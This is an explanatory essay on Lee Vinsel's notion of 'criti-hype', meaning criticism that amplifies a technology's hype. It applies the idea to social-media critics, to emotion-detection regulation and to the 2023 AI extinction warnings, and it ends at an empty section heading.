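# Lee Vinsel's Idea of "Criti-Hype" and Its Use in Arguments About AI

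## From the study of maintenance to the 2021 essay

Criti-hype is criticism that adopts exaggerated claims about a technology's power and helps to spread them. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word in 2021 to describe criticism of a wide range of technologies, from self-driving cars to genetic engineering. Writers on AI have since used it too, including opponents of the warnings that AI might cause human extinction. Hype exaggerates what a technology can do or how soon it will change society. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes its usual course as a rise in expectations and attention that often ends in disappointment, though some hyped technologies lead to breakthroughs.

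Vinsel works in science and technology studies (STS), which studies how science, technology and society shape one another. He began with energy policy and regulation, according to Webstock's *Lee Vinsel*, and in 2014 he and Andrew Russell, another historian of technology, helped to found The Maintainers, a research network on maintenance, repair and the mundane labour that keeps technology working. New Books Network's *About Lee Vinsel* lists his first book, *Moving Violations* (2019), on car regulation in the United States. He also hosts *Peoples & Things*, which Places Journal's *Lee Vinsel* describes as a podcast about human life with technology.

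### Innovation and innovation-speak

The network was founded on the complaint that people talk about technology as if it consisted of new inventions. In *Hail the maintainers*, a 2016 essay in the magazine Aeon, Russell and Vinsel argued that innovation is only a small part of what happens with technology. In April of that year, Fortune (2016) reported their argument and connected it with the train crashes, subway breakdowns and poisoned water that had recently brought infrastructure back into American public debate.

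They extended the argument to book length in *The Innovation Delusion* (2020). They are not against new things, and Vinsel said in an interview with Jonny Gordon-Farleigh (2020), also titled *The Innovation Delusion*, that they were happy to have antibiotics and concrete. They use "innovation" to mean the actual introduction of new things or new ways of doing business. They use "innovation-speak" for the talk that has grown up around it, such as "disruption" and "failing fast", which promotes novelty whether or not anything improves. They describe innovation-speak as "a sales pitch about a future that doesn't yet exist", a line Trevor Owens (2021) quotes in his review of the book for archivists. They add that beneath the optimism it is a rhetoric of fear, because it plays on people's worry that the world will leave them behind. They also argue that even actual innovation need not be good.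 Their example is crack cocaine, a new product that was cheap enough to spread quickly, displaced an older one and gave work to a great many entrepreneurs.

Talk of this kind can take time and esteem away from upkeep without anyone deciding to neglect it. In one of the book's examples, a composite of stories from librarians and archivists, an associate dean keeps giving speeches about digital transformation and virtual reality. The staff grow numb to the speeches, and eventually work out that they can reach their boss by performing innovation. The dean rewards whatever sounds new, so the staff supply it, while the work of keeping the library going often gets no notice.

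Money can also go to new things rather than upkeep. Most people in computing look after old software and the systems it runs on, yet in many fields the best pay and the largest budgets go to those who build new tools. Owens reports from the book that public funds for infrastructure often buy something bigger and costlier to maintain while the existing system keeps decaying. In *Decoding Innovation*, an account of a public conversation with the two authors, Brock (2020) highlights their contrast between preventive and deferred maintenance, and their phrase "slow disaster" for what years of neglect can amount to.

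It is harder to say how much of the neglect comes from innovation-speak. Gordon-Farleigh asked about a study, cited in the book, in which preventive maintenance at a large telecommunications firm returned 545% on the investment. Russell replied that big companies know this and spend heavily on upkeep, but their chief executives don't talk about it on stage. Vinsel called the neglect of maintenance "overdetermined" and attributed it to the human habit of postponing painful choices, quarterly reporting and short-term incentives in politics, as well as innovation-speak. The book's evidence for the influence of innovation-speak is strongest on status, meaning whose work gets noticed.

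In the same interview, Vinsel came close to the argument of his later essay. He said he had given up on journalists because news outlets short of time and money reproduce what companies tell them, and because readers will click on a "fun scary" story that AI is going to take their jobs. On this view, a frightening article can carry the same sales pitch as an enthusiastic one.

### How criti-hype works

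The essay, "You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype", appeared on the blogging site Medium early in 2021. This account of it relies on published descriptions and the excerpts they quote. Some of the longest excerpts are in Doug Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, whose title borrows Vinsel's own description of the word. Vinsel defines criti-hype as criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype", so the critic draws material from the hype while also adding to it.

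The process starts with a booster, someone who promotes a technology and often stands to make money from it. The booster announces that blockchain, say, or the self-driving car will transform society in the near future. A critic then accepts the predicted size and date of the change but says it will be harmful. Vinsel pictures the result as a start-up's press release covered with "hellscapes". The criticism makes the prediction more credible because the critic has no apparent interest in selling the technology, so readers who would discount a company's boast may well believe the critic.

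Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic, took up the word almost at once, in Pluralistic's *Criti-Hype* of 2 February 2021. He pointed to critics of "surveillance capitalism" who accept the advertising industry's boasts about changing minds through data-mining and then warn of mind control. (Shoshana Zuboff, who writes on surveillance capitalism, was one of Vinsel's own examples, according to UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype*.) He also pointed to worries about whom a self-driving car should hit when it cannot avoid a crash, which treat the car's judgement as the problem rather than its unreliability. Another example was the AI scientist who confesses to being about to cause mass unemployment. Doctorow likens this to a humblebrag, because somebody who admits to being an evil genius is still claiming to be a genius. The example stretches Vinsel's definition, since the booster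 and the critic are the same person.

In an invented case, a company sells software that it claims can analyze a two-minute video of a job applicant and predict with 95% accuracy whether that person will still be in the job a year later. One critic writes that employers will soon see into every worker's character, and that people the software labels as quitters will never work again. Another critic asks for the trial data. The company had scored 1,000 people whom employers hired regardless of their scores, and 800 of them stayed the year. The software was right about 810 people, only 10 more than if it had predicted that everyone would stay. This critic also finds that only forty firms use it.

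The better-informed article is at least as critical as the alarmed one, since applicants are losing jobs because of software barely more accurate than a blanket guess, and the company has misled its customers. But its trial data suggest a different remedy, a complaint about false advertising. The alarmed article describes the software as all-seeing, which suggests a need for strict rules on who may have it, and the company could print that description in its brochure. Vinsel doesn't oppose regulation itself, and told Gordon-Farleigh that he was "a regulatory state person". If the software had been right 950 times, however, the alarmed critic would have deserved to be taken seriously, and "criti-hype" would have been the wrong name for that critic's article.

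### Wishful worries

Vinsel was building on the phrase "wishful worries", used by David C. Brock, the historian at the Computer History Museum who wrote up the 2020 conversation. In *AI Risks*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2023) quote Brock's definition of these worries as problems "it would be nice to have", in contrast to "the actual agonies of the present". Such problems would be nice to have because they presuppose that a technology has succeeded. For example, parents can quarrel over designer babies only once genetic engineers have learned to design them. In The Technium's *Wishful Worries* (2022), Kevin Kelly remarks that entire academic departments study the ethics of engineering human beings, including cloning, even though there are no human clones.

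Brock's phrase covers the worry and the present troubles it distracts from. Vinsel adds that critics borrow the worry from the people selling the technology and return it to them in a more believable form.

Kelly is gentler than either. He sees wishful worry as a negative form of hype and thinks people need some of it, because somebody has to imagine the harms of a new thing as well as the benefits. He objects to laws and policies based on such worries before there is any evidence of harm. But his own list of things that did not exist shows how easily such judgements go wrong. He wrote that as of 2022 no car drove itself, although Waymo had been carrying passengers around the suburbs of Phoenix without a driver since 2020.

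In 2024 Vinsel turned the contrast with present agonies into advice on choosing a research topic. Neil Selwyn, who studies education technology at Monash University, summarises it in *Start Where the Pain Is*, on the site of the National Education Policy Center. Vinsel advises researchers who say they care about suffering to begin with people who are suffering now, for example because they lack safe housing or clean water, and only then ask which technologies play a part. His model is Julia Ticona, who recruited precarious workers in phone shops and petrol stations and slowly learned how mobile phones fitted into their working lives. She found harm that a study of the latest app would have missed, among people whom digital technology had already drawn into an unequal labour market. Like the work on maintenance, this approach gives old and ordinary technology the attention that usually goes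 to new technology.

### Three claims in one word

Someone who calls a piece of writing criti-hype is claiming that the critic overstates the technology, helps its sellers by writing about it, and gains from doing so. Any one of these claims can be true when the other two are false.

*Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* argues that a charge of hype is at heart a technical claim, about feasibility or fact, so the evidence has to come from tests of performance and counts of use. Doctorow used this kind of evidence in April 2022, in Pluralistic's *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype*, after Barack Obama had blamed "the algorithm" for the rise of conspiracy theories. He cited an experiment in which Facebook tried to increase voting among 61 million users, and about 280,000 people voted who would otherwise have stayed at home. Doctorow gives the effect as 0.39% (280,000 out of 61 million is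 nearer 0.46%), which comes to four or five extra voters in a precinct of 1,100. That is a feeble result for a supposed mind-control machine. Doctorow also says that margins of 0.39% do not decide elections in the United States, but George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million.

How widely a product is used is a separate question from how well it works. Selwyn admits being tempted to write critiques of emotion-detecting AI in classrooms without checking whether schools have adopted it, and reports that hardly any have. Such low adoption is a good reason to doubt that the product is doing much harm today, but it is weak evidence of whether the product works or how many schools will have it in five years.

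Whether criticism helps sellers depends on how investors and customers respond to it, so testing the product cannot settle the question. Doctorow suggests that Google could add Obama's condemnation to its sales literature, but he made up the brochure line himself. Better evidence would be real pitches that cite alarmed critics, or investors who say the alarm was one reason they invested. Selwyn suggests a plausible way criticism could help sellers. He argues that many education-technology firms care less about building a product than about developing the idea of one in a way that attracts further investment, and sustained attention from critics keeps that idea in circulation. But he also doubts that scathing articles are the reason such products have stayed out of schools, and if critics have so little influence over buyers, it is unclear why they would have much over investors. Criticism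 can also drive away customers or attract regulators. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* holds that hype always benefits some actors and harms others, but this does not establish who benefits when a particular critic adds to it.

Vinsel's excerpts discuss what critics themselves gain mainly in the case of universities. Since at least the 1990s, he writes, researchers have received significant grants to study the social and moral side of one "emerging technology" after another, meaning technology that its promoters call important but that is not yet in wide use. Many of these researchers, "though certainly not all", repeated or exaggerated the promoters' claims, and the worst became "professional concern trolls of technoculture". Selwyn's summary of the 2024 essay adds citations and book contracts to the rewards. Comparing these researchers' grants and citation counts with those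 of scholars who study sewers or old payroll software could test whether such rewards exist. Even a lopsided result would not show that the better-funded scholars were wrong about the dangers they studied. Critics can also exaggerate without being rewarded, as when an unpaid blogger believes a press release and repeats its claims.

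## The case against social-media critics and technology-ethics research

Vinsel's two leading examples of criti-hype were *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), a book by Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School, and *The Social Dilemma* (2020), a documentary in which former technology workers warn that social media manipulates its users. Both credit the platforms with great power over what people do and think. Researchers have measured parts of that power in experiments, which can help show how far the two works exaggerate it.

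### Zuboff on behaviour modification

The book is about a business model. In *Caveat Usor*, a shorter statement of her case, Zuboff traces it to Google in the early 2000s. Under pressure from investors, the company found that it had more data on users' behaviour than it needed to improve its service, and it used the surplus to predict which advertisements people would click. Firms that sell such predictions compete on accuracy. They first collect more data, then more kinds of data, from phones, cars and homes, and then discover that the most reliable predictions come from intervening in behaviour to steer people towards what a paying customer wants. Zuboff thinks this depends on people not noticing, which gives firms a reason to keep users ignorant.

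The incentive she describes is plausible. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020) analyses how platforms could act on it, starting from the point that more accurate predictions bring in more revenue. Suppose a platform tells a restaurant chain that 100 of the platform's 10,000 local users will visit this week, when only 80 would have gone anyway. If well-timed notifications bring in another 15, the forecast looks much better, though the platform understands its users no better. The platform has changed the behaviour of only 15 people in 10,000, so a firm can profit from modifying behaviour without having much power over anyone.

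Zuboff's evidence includes the mobile game Pokémon Go, whose maker, Niantic, began inside Google. Businesses such as McDonald's and Starbucks paid for the game to bring players to their locations. She also cites a confidential document that the newspaper The Australian uncovered in 2017. Written by two Facebook executives for advertisers, it described how the company could tell when young people felt "stressed" or "useless" and needed a confidence boost. It drew on data about 6.4 million students and young workers. Facebook denied targeting people in this way, and a former product manager, Antonio García Martínez, accused it of lying.

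Pokémon Go shows that a company can change where people walk, although the players had chosen a game that consists largely of walking to places. The leaked document is weaker evidence of power, because it was a sales document and because detecting that a teenager is miserable does not mean being able to sell that teenager something. It is much better evidence of what Facebook's staff were willing to offer advertisers, which is objectionable whether or not the advertisements worked.

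In *Book Review*, written for management scholars, Hafermalz (2021) found Zuboff's step from predicting behaviour to controlling it hard to follow. Zuboff's language became figurative where Hafermalz wanted to know which technology was involved and how well it worked. Zuboff interviewed 52 data scientists, but her book draws mostly on material such as patents, speeches and company programmes. Hafermalz wished that a computer scientist had annotated the claims taken from vendors' publicity. She pointed to a 2018 lawsuit in which advertisers alleged that Facebook had misled them about how many people their advertisements could reach. She also made Vinsel's argument without using the term "criti-hype", suggesting that a warning about all-powerful prediction may help the companies win over advertisers. Even so, the book convinced her that governments should do more to regulate these companies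 and protect privacy.

Zuboff's *Caveat Usor* contains answers to this kind of criticism, though she did not write it as a reply to Vinsel. She says surveillance capitalism is an economic logic and should not be confused with the technology it uses. She says the firms aim to guarantee outcomes "or at least the ever-improving approximation to such guarantees", which is more modest than her talk elsewhere of the remote control of people. She also thinks people underrate this form of power because it uses no violence and works outside their awareness. Part of her complaint doesn't depend on influence, since a company whose advertisements fail can still know a great deal about people who know almost nothing about it.

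### Thoughts that people did not intend to have

In the film *The Social Dilemma*, Tristan Harris says that because of designers' decisions, "Two billion people will have thoughts that they didn't intend to have." Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology and later began warning about AI. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* reports Vinsel's objection that Harris gave no evidence that designers can deliberately force unwanted thoughts on anyone.

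Harris's sentence could mean two things. The milder reading is that technology prompts thoughts people didn't intend to have, as when a phone buzzes with news of a cousin's wedding. Harris is obviously right about this, though church bells and newspaper headlines can do the same. Vinsel's objection applies to the more alarming reading, that designers pick a thought and put it into people's heads. A defender of Harris could reply that scale is what matters, because a few designers have never before decided when two billion people would be interrupted. That is a fair point about power over attention, but it doesn't show that designers have comparable power over belief.

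Techdirt also reports the journalist Joseph Bernstein's view that Facebook's sales pitch benefited from the alarm over Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that some people blamed for Brexit and Donald Trump's 2016 victory. Hafermalz notes that the consultancy's method of sorting voters by personality had not been empirically evaluated.

### What the experiments found

If platforms influence people without their noticing, we can't learn much by asking them about it. A better test is to change what one group sees, leave a similar group alone and compare the two. Zuboff relies on two such experiments by Facebook. One is the voting experiment that Doctorow used to show how weak Facebook's influence was. Zuboff calls the experiment's cues subliminal, although users saw a banner with a button to announce that they had voted.

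The other is *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), in which Adam Kramer of Facebook and two Cornell researchers, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, tested whether emotions spread through written posts alone. For one week in January 2012, they altered the News Feed, the stream of friends' posts, for 689,003 people. One group saw fewer posts with positive words, and another saw fewer with negative words. Each such post had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being left out of the feed, depending on the user. Two control groups lost a similar proportion of posts at random. Software then counted the emotional words in people's own posts.

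When Kramer and colleagues showed people fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in those people's own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When the researchers removed negative posts instead, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The participants who posted wrote about 200 words each that week, so the largest change amounts to one fewer positive word for every five people.

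Cohen's *d* expresses such a result as the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. Here *d* ranged from 0.001 to 0.02. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.02 means that a randomly chosen member of the control group would be more positive than a randomly chosen member of the altered group about 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The experiment also measured only the words people used, and people may write more gloomily among gloomy friends without feeling worse.

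Kramer and colleagues argued that these effects were important because the change to the feed was slight and so much else in daily life affects people's moods. They calculated that even a *d* of 0.001 would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013. Effects can also spread from person to person. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used rain as a natural experiment on millions of Facebook users. Rain changed the emotional content of people's messages and of their friends' messages in other cities where it was dry. For each person the rain affected directly, it indirectly affected about one or two others.

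The number of people a platform reaches matters for only some of the critics' claims. Tiny effects can matter in an election as close as Florida's in 2000. But Zuboff also worries about free will, and that concern depends on the size of the effect on each person, which does not grow when a platform gains another billion users.

The emotion experiment caused a scandal for a different reason. Facebook had not asked the participants for their consent. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook may not have followed the principles of obtaining informed consent or letting people opt out. As a private company, Facebook had no obligation to follow them. Critics can object to secret experiments on users without exaggerating what the experiments achieved.

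A later experiment tested the fear that social media divides people by showing them mostly views like their own. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that, during the 2020 US presidential election, researchers cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. The users saw more from sources on the other side and less uncivil language. The researchers found no measurable effect on eight outcomes they had specified in advance, including hostility between parties, extremity of views and belief in false claims. This is good evidence against the idea that a modest change to the feed would have calmed American politics that year. It is weaker evidence about what a decade of such feeds had already done, because the participants had already formed their opinions and still lived among people whose feeds had not changed.

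Other researchers have asked people to leave Facebook temporarily. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* describes one such study, run during the 2022 French presidential election, and pools its results with those of earlier studies. On average, people who deactivated their accounts reported well-being that was 0.05 standard deviations higher, enough to move someone in the middle of a ranking of 100 people up about two places. But staying on Facebook increased people's political knowledge.

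A small average effect is compatible with a large effect on a small share of people. Researchers would measure an average of 0.02 standard deviations if everybody moved by that amount, or if one person in fifty moved by a whole standard deviation and the rest did not move. On a platform with two billion users, one in fifty is 40 million people. The experiments therefore do not rule out serious harm to a minority, though researchers would have to look for that minority to show that it exists.

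These experiments leave much less room for the idea that platforms can reliably steer whole populations. Vinsel is right on this point about Zuboff's most dramatic passages and the alarming reading of Harris. But the experiments did not test the targeted advertising that pays for the system, so they cannot show how well the product at the centre of Zuboff's book works. Vinsel himself writes, in a passage from a 2025 essay that appears in Petit Fours' *On curiosity, critical affects, and AIxHealth* (2025), that the harmful effects of social media "seem real enough", and that criticism "is only compelling if it starts from a realistic picture" of the world.

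### Studying people who use technology

The combatively titled 2025 essay "Against Narcissistic-Sociopathic Technology Studies, or Why Do People USE Technologies?" responds to exaggerated criticism by proposing that scholars find out what people do with a technology and why. In *'Be Curious, Not judgmental' or What AI Critics Get Wrong!*, Johnson introduces an interview with Vinsel and connects this advice with criti-hype, because critics who begin with a verdict tend to put the technology at the centre of the story and so exaggerate its power. Vinsel says that scholars can keep any ethical principle they like and still try to understand people unlike themselves. Johnson adds that anyone who studied organisations this way would notice that much of their adoption of generative AI is for show.

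Zuboff's own career supports this advice. For her 1988 book on computers at work, she spent five years observing and interviewing people in paper mills, and Hafermalz finds that kind of material lacking in the later book. The companies would probably not have let Zuboff in, but she could have interviewed their users. Hafermalz herself relies on WhatsApp to keep up with family around the world and does not feel that it has robbed her of her own experience. Still, interviews can miss the influence Zuboff describes, because users may not know about it. A Pokémon Go player might sincerely say she stopped at a café because she was thirsty, when the game had led her to that street because the café had paid to attract players.

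In "Start Where the Pain Is", his 2024 essay on choosing research topics, Vinsel complains that scholars who speak out against injustice spend their working hours on "barely existing" technologies. He offers Julia Ticona's study of precarious workers as a counterexample. Earlier research on the "digital divide" had treated lack of access as the main problem for poor people, but the workers Ticona met had phones and depended on them.

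In his summary of the essay, Selwyn applies the charge to his own field, education technology. During the pandemic, some universities adopted online proctoring, software that watches students through their webcams while they sit exams, and critics wrote a stream of articles about it. Selwyn agrees that it was egregious where universities used it and that people there needed to resist it, but says most universities never adopted it. He thinks the larger harms come from bad software and decaying platforms that make life harder for students short of money and teachers close to burnout. He would rather study those harms and how universities use technology to suppress protest.

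This complaint about proportion is sensible, but it depends on knowing which technologies barely exist. Selwyn offers no figures for proctoring, and he lists facial recognition among the "emerging innovations" that distract critics. By the time he wrote, people were unlocking their phones with it every day, and Detroit police had arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, in January 2020 because of a false match.

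### Emotion detection and "Impossible AI"

Selwyn's other example, software that supposedly reads students' emotions, is also a main example in *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024), a paper on how to regulate what Sharma calls Impossible AI. The term covers systems that supposedly do what no system ever could, such as detect criminality in a face. Sharma's three cases are emotion and personality detection, predictive policing, and the prediction of gender or sexuality. He lists criti-hype among the barriers to regulating them in the United States.

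Sharma's example is Jeff Merkley, a Democratic senator from Oregon, who worried that governments could use emotion recognition to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. Sharma argues that this fear might lead to a ban on using the software at protests. Such a ban would not protect job applicants or criminal suspects, and it would support the manufacturers' claim that their products can read emotions, which could speed up sales for other uses. He wants critics to say instead that the software doesn't work.

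Sharma treats the campaign over the European Union's AI Act as a model. The first draft in 2021 would only have required companies using emotion recognition to notify people and protect their data. A coalition of civil-society groups replied that the technology rests on the false theory that each emotion produces the same facial expression in everyone. Psychologists have found that expressions vary by person and culture. The final Act banned emotion detection in workplaces and schools, and the use of biometric data to infer political opinions or sexual orientation. But law enforcement kept wide exemptions, and the Act did not ban gender prediction or place-based predictive policing.

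The campaign shows that lawmakers will listen to an argument about whether a product works, but not that this argument won more votes than alarm would have. In the United States, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute told a congressional hearing in 2020 that emotion recognition resembled discredited pseudoscience, and Senator Ron Wyden called it "bunk science" in 2023, yet Congress passed no ban. Sharma attributes part of the difference to political institutions and concedes that exaggerated fears may move public opinion.

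Resting a ban entirely on a claim of impossibility is also risky. Many researchers in the field think better data will solve the problem of variety in human expression. If a company produced a system that worked tolerably well, the argument that the technology is pseudoscience would fail, and Merkley's worry about dissidents would become urgent. A legislator can say both that the software does not work and that nobody should use it on a crowd even if it did. Dissidents are in danger in either case, because police who trust a useless detector will still detain the people it flags.

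### The case for acting early

Sharma and Selwyn both warn against criti-hype, but their advice conflicts. Selwyn treats the low uptake of emotion detection in schools as a reason for scholars to look elsewhere. Sharma presents a campaign that got emotion detection banned from schools as a model to follow. If the campaigners had waited until the technology was causing harm, they would have faced schools that had already bought the software and companies with revenue to defend.

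David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it cheaply but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Zuboff's account of Google's Street View fits this pattern. As Hafermalz summarises it, a company intrudes, people get used to it, and the company then adapts and redirects its practices. Hafermalz contrasts Germans' early resistance with the American response.

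Vinsel has reasons to be sympathetic to addressing problems early, since he and Russell have spent years arguing that it is cheaper to maintain a bridge than to rebuild it. But engineers know how bridges corrode because they have watched it happen to thousands of them, while a scholar writing about a product that hardly anyone uses has to guess what will go wrong and whether the product will survive.

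The guesses need to be only as accurate as the costs require. Suppose that studying and regulating a new technology costs £1 million, and that repairing the damage if it spreads costs £20 million. If early regulation always works, acting early on every candidate is cheaper as long as more than one in twenty would otherwise have spread and done that damage. Vinsel's complaint implies that the critics' success rate is low. Selwyn's two examples of products that failed to spread do not establish this, because social media was once an emerging technology too. A fair test would be to list the technologies that worried ethicists twenty years ago and count how many went on to cause the predicted harm. Even a rate well below one in twenty could justify early action if nobody could repair the damage.

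## Generative AI and the extinction warnings of 2023

Vinsel had complained about scholars who write on technologies that barely exist. That complaint did not apply to ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, which had about a hundred million weekly users within a year. But people could still exaggerate what such systems could do and what they would become. In the spring of 2023, two public statements warned that AI might threaten human survival. Several writers went further than Vinsel himself had and replied that the warnings were good for business. Some of them used the word "criti-hype", and others made a similar argument without it.

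### Vinsel's advice to managers

Vinsel's fullest statement on generative AI, software that produces text or images in response to a prompt, is his 2023 article for business readers, *Don't Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Drawing on Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, business-school professors who have studied technology bubbles, he argues that bubbles depend on stories about how a new technology will change the economy, and that the early stories are almost always wrong and tend to overstate what the technology can do.

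In April Vinsel told New Scientist that bubbles produce excitement and fear "but they are bad information environments" (quoted in quotesjournal 2023). According to the magazine, one reason was that OpenAI had refused to disclose how GPT-4, its newest model, worked, citing competition and safety, so outsiders had trouble checking what it could do. In his own article, Vinsel also blames the news media. The Wall Street Journal had reported that generative AI was already changing white-collar work, but Vinsel found only business leaders' speculation in the story. A manager who wanted to know whether a chatbot could answer customers' complaints might have read many articles that spring without finding one that described a trial.

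Vinsel thinks forecasters do badly because nobody can foresee how people will adapt a tool or use it to exploit others. His example is a paper by researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania on how many jobs language models would affect. Following the economist Gary Smith and the consultant Jeffrey Funk, he points out that the paper used the same US government database that Oxford University and Deloitte had used in a 2016 study to predict that automation would very probably eliminate many jobs by 2030. Seven years later, the trends did not seem to match that prediction, so he saw little reason to believe the new paper.

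This is a weak argument against the paper. Two studies can use the same database of job descriptions and still rest on very different assumptions about machines, and the 2016 forecast still had seven years left. The OpenAI paper also estimated which tasks language models could speed up, without predicting when firms would adopt them. Vinsel quotes Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The second half of the law is a reason to doubt that the forecasters' poor record means little will change.

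Vinsel's practical advice holds up better. He told managers to ask "What do we know?" and "What is the evidence?" before asking how the technology might evolve, and to be especially careful with claims from consultants, vendors and industry analysts. They could experiment cheaply, but should make workers disclose their use of the tools and consider limiting what company data goes into them, because ChatGPT invented references and Samsung employees had leaked confidential data by typing it into the chatbot. He expected any advantage from early adoption to fade once competitors had the same tools, as Nicholas Carr had argued about earlier software, so he told firms they had time to stop and think. That is sensible for a company, which can buy the software next year if it proves useful. A government deciding whether to prepare for a disaster may not get a second chance, so it has more reason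 to ask how the technology could evolve.

The article mentions the extinction warnings only briefly. Vinsel quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claiming that AI will eclipse the agricultural, industrial and internet revolutions combined. He then describes an open letter calling for a pause in AI development as a bleaker view that assumes a similarly outsized impact. Boosters and critics, he writes, are "united in promoting feverish visions of the future". He accuses the critics of overstating the technology, but he does not say in the article that they were helping OpenAI to sell it or that they gained anything themselves.

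Vinsel was ruder about a New York Times article in which the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris of *The Social Dilemma* and Harris's colleague Aza Raskin wrote that "we have summoned an alien intelligence". According to Techdirt, he responded that this was what happened when two of the worst thinkers on new technologies got together, presumably meaning Harari and Harris, and that both "bloviate free of empirical inquiry". The complaint about evidence was deserved for one claim in the article, that social media was the first contact between AI and humanity and that "humanity lost". That claim is hard to square with the small effects that researchers have measured on Facebook.

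In June 2023 Vinsel was a guest on VICE's *CYBER* (2023), in an episode titled "Big tech wants you to think AI will kill us all". In the blurb, VICE adds that people who tell you a technology could ruin us all are selling something. That claim is the programme's, and it goes further than Vinsel's article.

Since then Vinsel has often approached AI through other people's work. On his podcast he has talked to the linguist Emily Bender about what drives the AI bubble, in New Books Network's *Emily M. Bender on AI Hype*, and to the historian Thomas Haigh about "AI" as a brand, in a December 2025 episode listed in New Books Network's *Peoples & Things*. New Books Network's *John Warner* describes a conversation about teaching students to write, which had serious problems for years before ChatGPT made them worse. This is close to Vinsel's older theme that people blame or praise new technology and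 overlook what was already broken. In his 2025 interview with Johnson, he also discussed whether AI was in a bubble. Johnson said that students and people who use chatbots for companionship were users worth studying.

### The two statements

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published its open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute called on laboratories to pause training of more powerful systems for six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if they did not. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* quotes the letter's best-known question, whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The letter also raised concerns about disinformation and the automation of jobs. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023)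 reports that it drew more than 50,000 signatures in under two months.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as with pandemics and nuclear war. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* reports more than 350 signatories, including Altman, Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, described the statement as a "coming out" for people in the industry who had kept such worries private.

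The letter would have stopped OpenAI from training its next model for six months, and Altman did not sign it. The statement contained no specific demands, so an executive could sign it without committing the company to anything. If either document was an advertisement for AI companies, it was much more likely the statement.

Elon Musk had a different interest in the letter. Techdirt notes that his foundation supplied 3.5 million of the institute's 4 million euros in 2021. He signed the letter two weeks after incorporating his own AI company, xAI, and a pause would have given him time to catch up. That is a good reason to be suspicious of Musk, but he was not advertising his rival's product by asking the rival to stop work.

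### Doom as advertising

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, recommended Vinsel's essay before either document appeared. In a post on 15 February, LeCun (2023) called it excellent and described criti-hype as work that "magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology". Calling the dangers "imagined" assumes that they aren't real, which is the point in dispute. LeCun also worked for a company that was building AI and would have had to obey any new rules. His job doesn't make him wrong, but anyone who discounts Altman's warnings because of Altman's job should discount LeCun's reassurance for the same reason.

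Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies media coverage of technology, developed the commercial argument in Techdirt that April. She collected Altman's alarming remarks, such as his description of the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and concluded that OpenAI was frightening people as part of its marketing. She quoted Brian Merchant, a technology columnist at the Los Angeles Times, who argued that OpenAI need not worry about scaring customers away when it was selling "the fearsome power that your service promises". Weiss-Blatt thought the pitch would appeal above all to investors and future employees, who would want a part in building a superintelligence. She was harsher about Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI since the 2000s, because she thought they made a living from the panic itself, while Altman at least had a product.

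After the May statement, others said much the same. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Popular Science that the statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to a man who shouts "hold me back!" before a fight he has no intention of starting, but he also told the magazine that most of them meant well.

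Altman's case shows how hard it is to establish a motive from remarks like these. In one that Weiss-Blatt quotes, from 2016, Altman said his friends talked about AI attacking humanity, and he listed the guns, gold and gas masks he had stored for a catastrophe. OpenAI was then a small nonprofit with nothing to sell, though it needed donors and talented researchers. The fear could therefore have been useful to him even then, but he was plainly not promoting a chatbot that did not yet exist. New Lines Magazine argues that the hype and the panic come from the same people, but allows that those people may believe what they say. Even if every signatory was sincere, the warnings could still have worked as advertising, so sincerity alone does not answer the critics.

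The remarks that Weiss-Blatt collected show what Altman said, but not how investors or recruits responded. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation of why alarm and investment rose together. ChatGPT impressed some of the people who tried it enough to make them invest, and some enough to make them worry. The timing of the two statements fits this explanation, since Microsoft announced its multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, two months before the first of them. Years of talk about superintelligence could still have helped OpenAI attract money and staff before then.

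### *The AI Con*

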